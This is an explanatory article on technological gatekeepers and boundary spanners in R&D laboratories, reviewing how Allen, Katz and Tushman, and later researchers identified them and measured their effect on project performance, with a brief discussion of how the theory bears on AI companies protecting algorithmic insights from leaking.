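# Technological gatekeepers and boundary spanners in research and development laboratories

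## What a technological gatekeeper is

A technological gatekeeper is an engineer or scientist who has many work contacts both inside and outside the organization and who passes outside knowledge to colleagues. Thomas Allen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and his collaborators developed the idea in the late 1960s to explain how research and development (R&D) laboratories keep up with technology that other people invent. *Managing the Flow of Technology* (Allen, 1984), first published in 1977, brought together more than a decade of this work in large American companies. The theory may also help to show how knowledge leaves a laboratory, which matters to companies that develop AI and want to keep some of their research ideas secret.

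A medical-device company in Ireland provides an example of outside knowledge entering an R&D group. Whelan, Teigland and colleagues, in *How Internet technologies impact information flows in R&D; reconsidering the technological gatekeeper*, studied its 76-person R&D group in 2008. One member learned that toothpaste makers had begun using a new disposable plastic for their containers, and thought it might make the company's catheters more flexible. The group built numerous prototypes, but none gave the results it needed. It then turned to a colleague whom the researchers call Chris. He noticed an unusual technique that a technician had used to make one of the prototypes, and saw that it might suit a different job, crimping stents (squeezing a small mesh tube so that it can travel through a blood vessel). The technique worked, and the company applied for a patent.

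In the classic form of the theory, the same person hears of something outside the organization, sees which colleague could use it, and explains it in terms that fit the colleague's problem. At the Irish company, two people shared this work. One, the finder, had the outside source. The other, Chris, had very few outside sources but knew what the rest of the group was doing. In his words, "I know a little about a lot of different things."

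### The two conditions

Katz and Tushman (1979), in *External Communication and Project Performance*, define gatekeepers as people "strongly connected to internal colleagues and strongly linked to external domains". Researchers have usually applied this definition by counting anyone who ranks in the top fifth of the laboratory both for contacts inside it and for contacts outside it. They require both because each kind of contact is of limited use to the laboratory without the other.

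A gatekeeper needs contacts inside the laboratory as well as outside it, because someone with only outside contacts has nobody to pass information to. MIT OpenCourseWare slides on Allen's research describe engineers and scientists visiting a laboratory from abroad who had very high contact with foreign colleagues but too little contact in the host country to bring foreign technology into it. The people who did bring it in tended to be engineers and scientists who had worked abroad and then returned home. Katz and Tushman add that people with many outside contacts are often isolated within their own organization and often perform poorly. They criticize earlier studies for assuming that anyone who talks to outsiders also passes on what they hear.

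A person who talks with few colleagues can still help bring outside information into a laboratory if one of those colleagues is well connected. In the Irish group, Whelan and colleagues found an engineer or scientist who had many outside sources but talked regularly with very few people in the laboratory. One of those few was in frequent contact with at least six others and was an internal communication star, meaning someone whom many colleagues consult on technical matters.

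Someone with many contacts inside the organization but few outside it is not a gatekeeper. Katz and Tushman (1981), in *An Investigation Into the Managerial Roles and Career Paths of Gatekeepers*, compared two groups of project supervisors at a large American corporation, all of whom later rose into management. The supervisors who were gatekeepers averaged 74.3 work contacts a week inside the organization and 4.8 outside. Those who were not averaged 70.6 inside but only 1.5 outside. They could spread knowledge about as widely as the gatekeepers, but they had less outside knowledge to spread. Katz and Tushman argue that they also had more trouble understanding what outsiders told them, for reasons that apply to most engineers.

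By the same figures, even the gatekeepers had about fifteen conversations with colleagues for each one with an outsider. They stand out because their few outside conversations connect to a very large number of inside ones.

### The two-step flow

Researchers call this pattern a two-step flow, in which knowledge passes from outside to a few people, and from them to everyone else. The idea comes from research on the mass media. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the US presidential campaign of 1940. They found that many voters picked up news and arguments from acquaintances who followed the campaign closely, and they named these acquaintances opinion leaders. They had expected newspapers and radio to persuade voters directly. Others later described the same pattern in other settings, including school systems and the spread of innovations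 from early adopters to late ones.

Technical knowledge often needs reworking before a colleague can use it, whereas an opinion leader in an election can repeat what was in the newspaper and be understood. Whelan and colleagues therefore divide the gatekeeper's work into three tasks: acquiring outside information, translating it, and giving it to the people who can use it. Allen thought translation was the gatekeeper's main contribution. The story of the toothpaste plastic supports this view to some extent, since the news was of little use until somebody saw what else the work on the plastic could be good for.

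Researchers disagree somewhat about what the second step involves. In the usual account, outside knowledge reaches the laboratory through gatekeepers. Katz and Tushman propose that gatekeepers also teach colleagues how to talk to outsiders and interpret what they hear. If so, some of the gatekeepers' effect occurs in conversations they take no part in, and a count of their own contacts will understate it.

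### Why outside knowledge needs translating

The need for a translator follows from how organizations divide their work. The argument in Katz and Tushman runs roughly as follows.

It is impractical for everyone in an organization to follow everything, so organizations split into specialized groups. Members of a group constantly discuss the same problems and work with the same deadlines and equipment. Over time they develop their own vocabulary and ways of dividing a problem into parts. This makes communication within the group very efficient, because a few words can convey a lot of shared experience and misunderstandings are rare.

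The same habits get in the way when a member of the group talks to an outsider. Each side uses words that the other does not know or, worse, words that both use differently. Katz and Tushman call this difficulty communication impedance, by analogy with engineering, and it grows with the mismatch between the two groups' terms and assumptions. The message arrives intact, but the listener misinterprets it. Katz and Tushman describe the local language as a "double-edged sword", since a group that becomes better at its own work tends to become worse at learning from outsiders.

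A few people in a laboratory know both the technical language of the wider field and the one their colleagues use. These gatekeepers read or hear about an outside development, work out what it would mean for the laboratory's problems, and explain it in words their colleagues already use. According to the theory, gatekeepers should be rare. Almost anyone can meet outsiders at a conference, but understanding both the outside field and the inside work takes years of experience with each.

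### Local and universal tasks

Communication impedance varies with the type of technical work. People across a whole field define a universal task in the same way. For example, some project members in the laboratory that Katz and Tushman studied were trying to discover new knowledge about the physics of glass. A physicist at another company or a university would recognize the problem, the methods and most of the vocabulary. A local task is one that an organization defines by its own products and methods. The Irish company's work on its catheters is local because an engineer at a rival firm might describe, measure and try to solve a very similar problem in other ways.

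The theory predicts that on local tasks, direct contact with outsiders should do most engineers little good, and a project should benefit from having a gatekeeper. On universal tasks, everyone on the project can talk to outsiders directly, so a gatekeeper should be unnecessary and could even get in the way. Earlier research fits the second prediction, since it found that more productive academic scientists had more contact with colleagues at other universities. But this is only a correlation, and productive scientists may simply attract more contacts.

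The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term absorptive capacity in 1990 for an organization's ability to recognize, take in and use outside knowledge. It depends on prior knowledge, since people learn most easily what connects to what they already know, and on how well members communicate with each other. Haas (2015), in *Crowding at the frontier*, draws three cases from their work. If most employees already know enough to follow outside developments, a gatekeeper need only watch for them. If the gap between what employees know and the outside knowledge is wide, somebody has to translate. If nobody can predict which part of the firm will find a piece of outside knowledge useful, relying on one or two gatekeepers may do harm, and the firm does better with many people in contact with the outside.

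### Gatekeepers, boundary spanners and knowledge brokers

The literature uses several names loosely for people in these positions, and Haas reviewed 113 works to try to sort them out. The confusion arises partly because "gatekeeper" already had another meaning. In 1947 the psychologist Kurt Lewin used it for people who control what gets through, beginning with whoever decides which food reaches the family table. Media research still uses it in this sense, for example for an editor who chooses what to print. Allen's gatekeeper does nearly the opposite, bringing in knowledge that would otherwise stay outside, and has no power to stop colleagues from finding it independently.

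"Boundary spanner" is the broader term. It covers anyone whose contacts cross the boundary of an organization or of a unit within it, even if those contacts have nothing to do with technology. Salespeople are boundary spanners, and so are company directors who sit on several boards. Haas treats gatekeepers as boundary spanners who mainly gather knowledge and pass it on. She also lists good connections inside the organization among the characteristics of boundary spanners in general. Katz and Tushman warned against assuming this, and the visiting engineers in Allen's research are a reason to agree with them. It is safer to call people boundary spanners based on their outside contacts alone, whether or not colleagues inside the organization listen to them.

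In the most common usage, a knowledge broker connects groups without belonging to any of them, as a consulting firm does when it carries design ideas from one client to another. Some authors use the term for people who belong to two overlapping groups, which makes a broker hard to distinguish from a gatekeeper. Membership matters to a laboratory with secrets because an employer can train, question or dismiss a gatekeeper but has much less control over a broker.

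### From knowledge coming in to knowledge going out

All of this research began with managers who wanted more outside knowledge in their laboratories. AI companies, in contrast, want to keep their algorithmic insights from getting out. These insights are techniques or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, and they are distinct from a model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that some insights are short enough to explain in casual conversation.

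Such insights would plausibly escape through gatekeepers, who talk to outsiders more than most of their colleagues do. Because so many people consult them, they also hear about a great deal of work besides their own. And the skill that lets them explain an outside idea in the laboratory's terms should also let them explain the laboratory's work to outsiders. If so, a company could protect much of what it knows by focusing on a few people.

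An isolated boundary spanner, who contributes little to the flow of knowledge into the laboratory, could be as likely a source of leaks as a gatekeeper. Inside contacts matter so much for bringing knowledge in because it has to reach the one colleague who can use it. Leaks do not depend on such contacts, since even a researcher whom nobody consults knows his or her own project and may give it away in a single conversation with a competitor.

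The distinction between local and universal tasks also raises doubt about whether insights need a gatekeeper to pass between AI companies. Researchers at different companies have read many of the same papers and use much of the same mathematics, so a new idea about how to train a model is probably close to universal. Almost anyone who knows it could explain it to a peer elsewhere without a gatekeeper to translate. An insight that depends on one company's own code and hardware is more local. A gatekeeper's skill would matter more in that case, although such an insight may also be too long to pass on in conversation.

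Contact records alone are not enough to tell which of these possibilities is right. Katz and Tushman asked people whom they had talked to about work and how often, but not what was said or who learned from whom. A conversation that brought in a useful method would look the same in the data whether or not it also carried one out. To show that gatekeepers are also the main route outward, one would need evidence that leaks come from them more often than would be expected from their share of the laboratory's knowledge and outside contacts.

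## Communication surveys: how gatekeepers are identified

Researchers usually look for gatekeepers by running a sociometric survey, in which they ask people whom they talk to and build a network from the answers. Internal communication stars are easy to find this way because many colleagues name them. To learn which stars are also gatekeepers, researchers must also measure contact with outsiders, which is harder because outsiders do not fill in the survey.

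### The first comparisons

Allen and Cohen (1968) surveyed two laboratories in an early study of this kind, *Information flow in R & D laboratories*, which appeared first as a working paper and the following year in a journal. They found that the organization of the work and the social relations among the staff together shaped the network of technical conversation. Compared with others in the laboratory, the stars who gave colleagues information either made more use of people outside the organization or read the literature more.

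This result could easily have been the opposite, because Allen and Cohen's stars qualified by their position inside the laboratory, regardless of their outside sources. The people whom colleagues consulted most might have been those who knew the laboratory's own equipment best and paid little attention to anything else.

A star who mainly talks to outsiders could leak knowledge as well as bring it into the laboratory, while one who mainly reads can bring in a great deal without leaking any.

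Allen later made similar comparisons in more laboratories, and MIT OpenCourseWare slides summarize the results. High communicators read significantly more refereed journals than the rest of the staff in nine of the ten laboratories where he compared readership. He also compared regular informal contacts outside the organization in seven laboratories, including six of those ten, and high communicators had significantly more in all seven.

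Allen found significant differences in nine of ten comparisons, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two groups did not really differ, each comparison would have had about a one-in-twenty chance of reaching the usual threshold for significance, so ten comparisons would produce an average of 0.5 significant results.

The comparisons are between averages, so a few stars might have had a great many outside contacts while the rest had no more than anyone else. Length of service could also explain part of the difference, because people who have spent twenty years in a field have had time to get to know others inside and outside their laboratory. Allen's results are good evidence that stars as a group are better informed about the outside world, but weaker evidence about how many individual stars are gatekeepers.

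### Allen's profile of the gatekeeper

According to the same slides, Allen found that gatekeepers were the highest technical performers in their organizations and not "just communicators". Most were first-level technical supervisors or ranked lower. He seldom found them in higher management or on the technical ladder, a separate promotion track that some companies offer to experts who do not want to manage people. Gatekeepers had to be at least receptive to people who approached them. Allen also thought they were easy to identify, since everyone in the laboratory knew who they were.

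Gatekeepers also tend to be experienced. Whelan and colleagues note that the original studies seldom found a gatekeeper with fewer than five years in the organization, because building a network of colleagues takes time.

Later data, with one exception, support the profile's claim about rank. In the laboratory that Katz and Tushman studied, between 71 and 80 percent of the gatekeepers were also project supervisors, depending on the type of project. Katz and Tushman reported that the usual range in other research was 50 to 80 percent. In the Irish medical-device group, however, Whelan and colleagues found that a communication star was as likely to be an engineer as a senior manager. The only link they found with the organization chart was that people who were not stars tended to be technicians. The Irish group had only four gatekeepers, too few to say much about their usual rank.

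If the profile is right, a company that cut its gatekeepers off from outsiders to protect its secrets would harm itself by restricting its best technical staff. Many of them also supervise a project, so they know at least that project's work in some detail and have a legitimate need to discuss it.

### How Katz and Tushman ran their survey

Katz and Tushman's survey is the best documented of the early ones. It covered the 345 professional staff among the 735 employees at a large American corporation's R&D facility, which was on a separate site from the rest of the company. These staff worked in seven departments on 61 projects, with each person on only one project.

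Once a week for fifteen weeks, the researchers asked all 345 people to list everyone they had talked to about work that day, inside and outside the laboratory, and how many times. The days were chosen at random, with each weekday used equally often. The overall response rate was 93 percent. Whelan and colleagues instead asked people whom they discussed technical issues with at least once a week. Asking about a single day relies less on memory, but any one day may be unusual, so the survey needed to sample many.

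Katz and Tushman sorted the conversations by where the other person worked:

- the same project
- elsewhere in the department
- elsewhere in the laboratory
- elsewhere in the corporation
- outside professional organizations, such as universities, consulting firms and professional societies
- outside businesses that dealt with the company, such as suppliers, vendors and customers

They added the last two categories together to measure outside contact. A gatekeeper was anyone in the top fifth for both outside contact and communication within the department.

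These choices affect who qualifies as a gatekeeper. If people in other departments often consulted an engineer, the internal ranking would not count those conversations. The external ranking would count a conversation with a supplier about a delivery as much as one with a university physicist about a new result.

The survey also left out some kinds of contact through which secrets might leak. It did not cover written communication, and its instructions excluded strictly social contacts, so a researcher might well have omitted a dinner with a friend at another company, even after revealing too much. Its examples of outside contacts did not include rival companies, although an engineer could meet their staff through a professional society. It also did not cover the facility's other 390 employees, some of whom presumably had information useful to competitors.

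The answers about internal contact were fairly reliable. Of the conversations within the laboratory that anyone reported, 68 percent were reported by both people. A rough calculation, which is not in Katz and Tushman's paper, shows that this rate could arise if nobody invented a conversation and each person independently recorded 81 percent of those that took place. Out of 100 conversations, both people would record about 66, only one person would record about 31, and about 3 would go unrecorded. The 66 are 68 percent of the 97 that somebody recorded. Missing responses would explain some of the omissions.

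Katz and Tushman could not check reports of outside conversations in the same way, because the other party was not in the survey and they had only the respondent's account.

### How many gatekeepers the rule finds

Katz and Tushman report how many projects had gatekeepers, but not how many gatekeepers there were. They did not do the calculations in this part of the section, which use the published figures.

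If internal and outside contact were unrelated, a fifth of the people in the top fifth for internal contact would also be in the top fifth for outside contact by chance. They would make up 4 percent of the staff, or about 14 of the 345.

Katz and Tushman found gatekeepers in 20 projects and none in 40 others. Nobody belonged to two projects, so there were at least 20 gatekeepers, and probably exactly 20. Of these 20 projects, 5 were research, 8 were development and 7 were technical service, and supervisors made up 80, 75 and 71 percent of their gatekeepers, respectively. Those percentages match 4 out of 5, 6 out of 8 and 5 out of 7, and if each project had one supervisor, no other numbers of gatekeepers would fit.

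About 69 people were in the top fifth for outside contact, and 20 of them, or 29 percent, were also in the top fifth for internal contact. If the two rankings were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 14 people, or 20 percent, and an overlap of 20 or more would occur only about 3 percent of the time. So the same people probably did tend to rank high on both, but the tendency was modest.

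Evidence from other organizations is weaker still. Whelan and colleagues applied the top-fifth rule to the Irish group and found 4 gatekeepers, 10 internal stars only, 10 external stars only, and 46 people who were neither. Chance alone would produce about 3 gatekeepers among these 70 people, and 4 or more about 29 percent of the time. Whelan and colleagues also describe a 2003 study by Harada of a Japanese R&D firm, where the people with the most outside contact were largely different from those with the most internal contact.

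Most of the people who talk to outsiders a great deal are boundary spanners whom relatively few colleagues consult, so a company that tried to prevent leaks by watching only its gatekeepers would miss them. In Katz and Tushman's laboratory, about 49 of the 69 people with the most outside contact were not gatekeepers. The proportion was the same in the Irish group, at 10 out of 14, but its external ranking also counted use of the internet and academic publications, so some of the 10 may seldom have spoken to an outsider.

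Because the rule requires gatekeepers to be in the top fifth of both rankings, they can never make up more than a fifth of the staff, even if everyone in the laboratory talks often with outsiders and colleagues. The table shows how much the numbers depend on this cutoff for a staff of 345.

| Cut-off for each ranking | Largest possible number of gatekeepers | Number expected if the rankings are unrelated |
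|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 34 | 3 |
| Top fifth | 69 | 14 |
| Top quarter | 86 | 22 |
| Top third | 115 | 38 |

Counting gatekeepers with the top-fifth rule cannot test the theory's prediction that they are rare, because the rule limits their number whether or not the prediction is true. A better test would measure how much of the laboratory's outside contact passes through a given number of people. Outside contact would be concentrated if the top fifth accounted for 80 percent of it, but if they accounted for 25 percent, they would have only slightly more outside contact than their colleagues.

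### Objections to the measurements

Some of the cut-offs are arbitrary. Whelan and colleagues say so about their requirement that two people talk at least once a week, though they add that this is a fairly heavy degree of regular communication. Katz and Tushman acknowledge that researchers have used slightly different criteria to identify gatekeepers, but argue that the underlying idea has always been the same.

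A stronger defense of the classification is that it is related to project performance and consistent over time. Katz and Tushman found that having a gatekeeper went with better performance in one type of project and worse performance in another, which would be surprising if the label were meaningless. Taylor (1977), in *A longitudinal analysis of technical communication in research and development*, found that surveys of 184 engineers identified gatekeepers consistently over five years. These findings suggest that people well above the cutoff differ from people well below it, but they don't show that a fifth is the right cutoff.

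Differences in how carefully people fill in a survey are a more serious problem. An engineer who records nine in ten conversations will appear to have 50% more than a colleague who has just as many but records six in ten. Because the careful engineer's count will be higher both inside and outside the laboratory, the survey could mistake careful engineers for gatekeepers. This might explain the six extra gatekeepers in Katz and Tushman's laboratory. Taylor's finding does not rule it out, because people who record their conversations carefully probably still do so five years later.

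The best remedy for exaggerated reports is to count a conversation only if both people report it. Whelan and colleagues did this for internal contacts, 64 percent of which both parties had reported, to keep people who exaggerated from distorting the network. Under this rule, nobody can be identified as an internal star by exaggerating, although careful respondents keep a small advantage. The remedy does not work for outside contacts unless the researchers also survey the outsiders.

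Fifteen working days is also a small sample of a person's outside contacts. At the rates Katz and Tushman later reported for supervisors, a gatekeeper would have about 14 outside conversations in that time, and a supervisor who was not a gatekeeper would have 4 or 5. Two such people would rarely be confused in a survey. But many of the staff must have been close to the cut-off, and their classification would have depended partly on which days the researchers chose.

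Gatekeepers' relationships with outsiders make this worse. According to Macdonald and Williams (1993), cited by Whelan and colleagues, a gatekeeper's outside contacts are mostly acquaintances who serve a specific purpose rather than friends. A gatekeeper may call on each of them only a few times a year, so a survey that samples one day in five will miss most conversations with any one of them.

Counting conversations can identify a gatekeeper who talks to many acquaintances only rarely, but it can give the same rank to an engineer who talks often to one person. Suppose that one engineer talks once to each of 30 outside acquaintances during the fifteen weeks, while another phones the same supplier twice a week. Each has 30 conversations, of which the survey would record about 6, so the two would rank equally. The difference between them matters for knowledge coming in, since thirty people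 are likely to know more new things than one. It matters at least as much for leaks, because the first engineer could give a secret away to many more people.

Even a perfect count of conversations would not show that knowledge moves in two steps. Harada inferred from his data that people with many outside contacts pass what they learn to internal stars, who pass it on to everyone else. Whelan and colleagues object that he relied entirely on statistical measures of communication, which may suggest this sequence but cannot demonstrate it. The same objection applies to inferences from the American surveys. Whelan and colleagues therefore also interviewed 11 members of the Irish group about how information reached them and what they did with it. Interviewers can trace a piece of knowledge from one person to the next, as they did with the toothpaste plastic, but interviews cover only a few cases,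 and people are more likely to remember those in which something useful happened.

Haas argues that researchers lack tools for measuring how gatekeepers and boundary spanners behave and how well they perform, and that this may be one reason the definitions are so confused. For example, a count of contacts cannot measure how willing somebody is to share what they know.

### Asking colleagues or managers instead

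If everyone in a laboratory knows who the gatekeepers are, as Allen claimed, a long survey may be unnecessary. Asking people which colleagues keep them informed about outside technology may be enough.

Unlike counts of conversations, nominations of this kind take usefulness into account. A project administrator who talks to everybody about schedules might rank high for internal contact, but nobody would name that person as a source of technical news. Even people on the edge of the network can be good judges. Whelan and colleagues found their interviews with two people who were not stars quite valuable, and suggest that such people are often better placed to observe how information moves around the group.

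The main weakness of nominations is that people can name only those whose help they have noticed. The Irish engineer who had many outside sources but talked regularly to very few people in the group would probably get few votes. Colleagues would be more likely to credit the internal star who passed the information on. Reputation may also mislead them, since a well-known senior engineer could keep getting votes long after losing touch with the field. A survey of actual conversations is less prone to this error.

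Managers are probably worse than colleagues at identifying gatekeepers, because they take part in fewer of the conversations. Katz and Tushman asked nine managers and directors to rate only the laboratory projects whose technical work they knew well enough to judge. The average project received 4.7 ratings, so a typical manager could judge only about half of the projects. Managers seem unlikely to know whom people consulted on the others.

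Most gatekeepers are supervisors, so a manager in doubt might reasonably name the project's supervisor, but most supervisors are not gatekeepers. In Katz and Tushman's laboratory, about 15 supervisors were gatekeepers. Assuming each of the 61 projects had one supervisor, a manager who named them all would find three-quarters of the gatekeepers, but would be wrong about three-quarters of the people named.

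Nominations would be even less reliable for finding the source of a leak. Colleagues notice when somebody brings in useful news from outside, because they benefit from it. But they are seldom present when that person talks to an outsider, and have no particular reason to learn what he or she said.

Surveys depend on what people choose to report. The engineers in Katz and Tushman's study had little to gain by hiding their outside contacts, since the researchers wanted to know how useful knowledge got in. In a company looking for leaks, people with the most to hide would have the most reason to omit conversations, and researchers could not check their answers with the outsiders. Email logs and patent records avoid some of this problem because they do not rely on self-reports.

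## Project comparisons: when gatekeepers help and when they do not

When Katz and Tushman reviewed the research in 1979, they found almost no direct evidence on whether projects do better work with gatekeepers than without them. Other researchers had written case histories of industrial innovations. A few communication studies gave indirect support for the idea that gatekeepers help, including *Technology Transfer as a Function of Position on Research, Development, and Technical Service Continuum* by Allen, Tushman and Lee (1979). Katz and Tushman compared the two kinds of project directly in the American laboratory where their survey had found gatekeepers in 20 projects and none in 40 others, and published the results in 1980.

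They had the laboratory's nine managers and directors separately rate the overall technical performance of the projects they knew, on a seven-point scale from very low to very high. The raters considered schedule, budget and cost, as well as how innovative and adaptable a project was and how well it cooperated with the rest of the company. They agreed fairly well, and their averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.81, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

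Projects with gatekeepers had an average rating of 4.70, and those without had an average of 4.53, a difference that is not statistically significant. Given how much the ratings varied, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 in favor of projects without gatekeepers to about 0.6 in favor of projects with them. A large general benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

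Katz and Tushman had expected to find no overall difference. Their theory predicts that gatekeepers help with local tasks but are unnecessary or harmful for universal ones, so the two effects should partly cancel out in an average over all projects.

### Opposite results in research and development

To test this, Katz and Tushman asked the professional staff to classify their own projects. Research meant producing new knowledge, or using basic knowledge to solve a particular problem. Development meant combining existing ideas, perhaps with some new knowledge, into a distinctly new product or process. Technical service meant improving the cost or performance of existing products and processes. Katz and Tushman treated research as universal and the other two as local.

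| Type of project | Projects with a gatekeeper | Projects without | Correlation between having a gatekeeper and performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 5 | 9 | −0.47 |
| Development | 8 | 15 | 0.51 |
| Technical service | 7 | 16 | No significant difference |

Research projects with gatekeepers performed worse than those without, and development projects with gatekeepers performed better. If ratings varied about as much within each type of project as they did overall, the correlations correspond to a gap of about 0.7 points in research and 0.8 in development. Both gaps are about one standard deviation of the ratings, so they would matter to a manager.

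The development result follows from the theory, since engineers need a translator most when their work is local. If scientists need no translator, a gatekeeper would add little to a research project, but that does not explain why research projects with a gatekeeper did worse. Their members may have relied on the gatekeeper for outside news and learned less than they would have from their own contacts. Katz and Tushman found no significant differences in average outside contact between the groups they compared, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation because there were so few projects. Another possibility is that these projects were already weak, and one person became the gatekeeper because the others did not keep up with the field.

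An earlier analysis of the same laboratory also suggests that research projects do better when everyone has outside contacts. Katz and Tushman (1979), in *Communication Patterns, Project Performance and Task Characteristics*, measured how unevenly the members of each project shared its outside conversations. Research projects performed worse when a few members had most of the contact with outside professionals, such as university scientists. This measure has the advantage of not depending on who fell just above the cutoff for gatekeepers. But the analysis uses the same survey and ratings, so it is not independent confirmation.

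The result for research is statistically weaker than it looks. Katz and Tushman's significance levels, below 5 percent for research and below 1 percent for development, match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests give about 9 percent for research and about 1 percent for development. The average for research projects with gatekeepers also comes from only five projects. If the managers had rated one of them 1.5 points higher, the gap would have shrunk from about 0.7 points to 0.4.

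The evidence that the effect depends on the type of work is better. Katz and Tushman (1980), in *The Influence of Gatekeepers on Project Performance in a Major R&D Facility*, tested whether the performance difference between projects with and without gatekeepers varied among the three types of work, and obtained an F statistic of 4.73. If the difference were the same for all types, a value this large would occur only about 1 percent of the time. So it is reasonable to believe that gatekeepers were more useful in development than in research, but it is still unclear whether they harmed research projects.

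### Why technical service was different

Technical service work is at least as local as development, so Katz and Tushman expected gatekeepers to help there too. When they found no difference between service projects with and without gatekeepers, they proposed that the two types of work differ in who has the expertise. Development projects use technology that is changing, and the people who understand it best are usually on the project. Technical service projects use mature technology that senior managers also understand. These managers can follow outside developments and pass on what matters through the chain of command, so the project does not need a gatekeeper.

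This explanation is plausible, and Katz and Tushman cite work by Allen, Tushman and Lee, and by others, to support it. But they proposed it after seeing the results, and they did not test it by comparing the outside contacts of the senior managers responsible for stronger and weaker projects. On their account, gatekeepers are useful only when the work is both local and fast-changing, which is a narrower claim than the one they set out to test.

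In an earlier analysis, Katz and Tushman found that technical service projects performed better when a few members had most of the contact with outside professionals. This can be consistent with the finding that gatekeepers made no difference, because the two measures are different. A person who handles a project's outside contacts does not count as a gatekeeper if they seldom talk to the rest of the department. Katz and Tushman thought that in the better technical service projects this person was most likely the project manager.

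The earlier analysis also separated conversations with outside professionals from those with customers and suppliers, while the gatekeeper study combined them. Technical service projects had more contact with customers and suppliers than any other type, and this contact had no significant relation to performance. An engineer on such a project could therefore qualify as a gatekeeper mainly through conversations that did little for its technical work. If so, the study might have found a benefit from gatekeepers on these projects if it had defined them only by their contact with outside professionals.

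### Relaying and coaching

Gatekeepers might help a local project only by relaying outside knowledge, or they might also coach their colleagues to deal with outsiders themselves. Katz and Tushman reasoned that if gatekeepers only relay, their colleagues should find it as hard to learn from outsiders as engineers on projects without a gatekeeper do. If gatekeepers also coach, projects with a gatekeeper should perform better the more their other members talk to outsiders. The table shows the correlations between outside contact and performance, where "the leader" means the gatekeeper in projects that had one and the supervisor in projects that did not.

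| Type of project | Whose outside contact | With a gatekeeper | Without a gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | All members | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Research | All except the leader | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Development | All members | 0.31 | −0.45 |
| Development | All except the leader | 0.55 | −0.21 |
| Technical service | All members | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| Technical service | All except the leader | 0.64 | −0.03 |

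In development and technical service projects, outside contact correlated with better performance if the project had a gatekeeper and with somewhat worse performance if it did not. The positive correlations became stronger when Katz and Tushman left out the gatekeeper's own conversations. This is hard to explain if gatekeepers only relay outside information, because their contacts would then be the ones that matter, and leaving them out should weaken the correlations.

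Research projects with more outside contact tended to perform better whether or not they had a gatekeeper, as the theory predicts for universal tasks. Katz and Tushman suggest that gatekeepers may have hindered their colleagues in research, because the correlation between the other members' outside contact and project performance was 0.37 with a gatekeeper and 0.70 without. But the 0.37 comes from only five projects, so the true correlation could be almost anything, and the difference is weak evidence that gatekeepers were a hindrance.

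The evidence for coaching is also weak, but less so. The correlation of 0.55 comes from eight development projects and the correlation of 0.64 from seven technical service projects. Neither would be significant at the usual threshold in a two-sided test. However, both types of project show the same contrast between projects with and without gatekeepers. With the two types combined, a contrast this large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time.

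Among technical service projects with gatekeepers, those in which the gatekeepers' colleagues had more outside contact performed better. Yet projects with gatekeepers did no better on average than projects without them. These findings are compatible because the correlation was measured only within the gatekeeper group, so it does not show how well that group performed overall. Perhaps gatekeepers made outside contact more productive in technical service, but the other projects got what they needed from senior managers.

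Nobody observed any coaching, and other processes could produce the same pattern. Colleagues might bring back half-understood news from a supplier or a conference, and the gatekeeper might then correct their misunderstandings. The gatekeeper would still be translating the news, but colleagues would be collecting it. Or some projects might simply have had several people who were good at learning from outsiders, and only the most active ranked high enough to count as a gatekeeper.

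Observing what happens after a gatekeeper leaves could distinguish these explanations. Colleagues who had learned to deal with outsiders should still be able to do so, at least for a while, but those who had depended on the gatekeeper to interpret what they heard should quickly lose the benefit. Katz and Tushman measured communication over a single period of fifteen weeks, so they could not make this comparison.

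Whether a gatekeeper relays or coaches matters for knowledge leaving the laboratory as well as entering it. A gatekeeper who only relays adds one person to those who can easily explain the laboratory's work to outsiders, while one who coaches may add several, who could do so even in the gatekeeper's absence. But the performance ratings do not show whether this happened. A project that gave away a valuable idea would have lost nothing on schedule, cost or innovativeness, and its managers might well have rated it highly.

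### Supervisors who were not gatekeepers

Most gatekeepers also supervise a project, but Katz and Tushman's results suggest that other supervisors cannot do the same job just by talking to more outsiders. Among supervisors who were not gatekeepers, those with more outside contact had worse-performing projects, with correlations of −0.51 for the 15 development projects and −0.34 for the 16 technical service projects. For gatekeepers, the corresponding correlations were positive, at 0.37 and 0.77.

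The positive correlations are uncertain because the samples are small and because Katz and Tushman's papers are inconsistent about which gatekeepers were included. Two of the papers give the correlations for 6 development and 5 technical service supervisors who were also gatekeepers. Their 1981 paper gives the same two correlations for all 8 development and 7 technical service gatekeepers, including those who were not supervisors. Both accounts are unlikely to be right, since adding the other gatekeepers would probably have changed the correlations. The negative correlations do not have this problem.

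Katz and Tushman's explanation is that supervisors face the same communication impedance as their subordinates. Their unproductive conversations with outsiders also take time away from the project.

But the negative correlations could also arise because poor performance leads to outside contact. A supervisor whose project is behind schedule or over budget has good reason to call suppliers, consultants and dissatisfied customers. Nothing in the data rules this out. If it is the main explanation, the correlations show only that supervisors ask for help when they are in trouble, not that they are bad at learning from outsiders.

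The way Katz and Tushman classified people could also have contributed. A supervisor with extensive outside contact counted as a non-gatekeeper only if they ranked below the top fifth for contact within the department. Among non-gatekeepers, then, the supervisors who talked most to outsiders would tend to talk less to colleagues, and their projects may have suffered for that reason instead. This effect is probably small, because Katz and Tushman had found no consistent relation between contact with colleagues and performance in this laboratory.

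### Other explanations for the results

Many of the usual objections to such a study do not easily explain why gatekeepers were associated with worse performance in research projects but better performance in development projects. For example, managers probably knew the gatekeepers well and may have rated their projects generously, but this would have raised the ratings of research projects too. Katz and Tushman also compared staff on projects with and without gatekeepers, and found no significant differences in age, education or time on the project. The opposite results for research and development held whether members thought the techniques and skills they needed were changing quickly or slowly. This last check is weak for research, however, because it divides only five projects with gatekeepers into two groups.

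A project's success might attract contacts instead of resulting from them. Katz and Tushman warn that correlations cannot establish which causes the other, and think that both probably happen. All the gatekeepers had been on their projects for almost two years or more, so managers had not recently moved well-connected people into projects that were already doing well. An engineer could still have become well connected because the project was succeeding, as colleagues and outsiders came to ask how it was done. That would help explain the result for development, but not the one for research.

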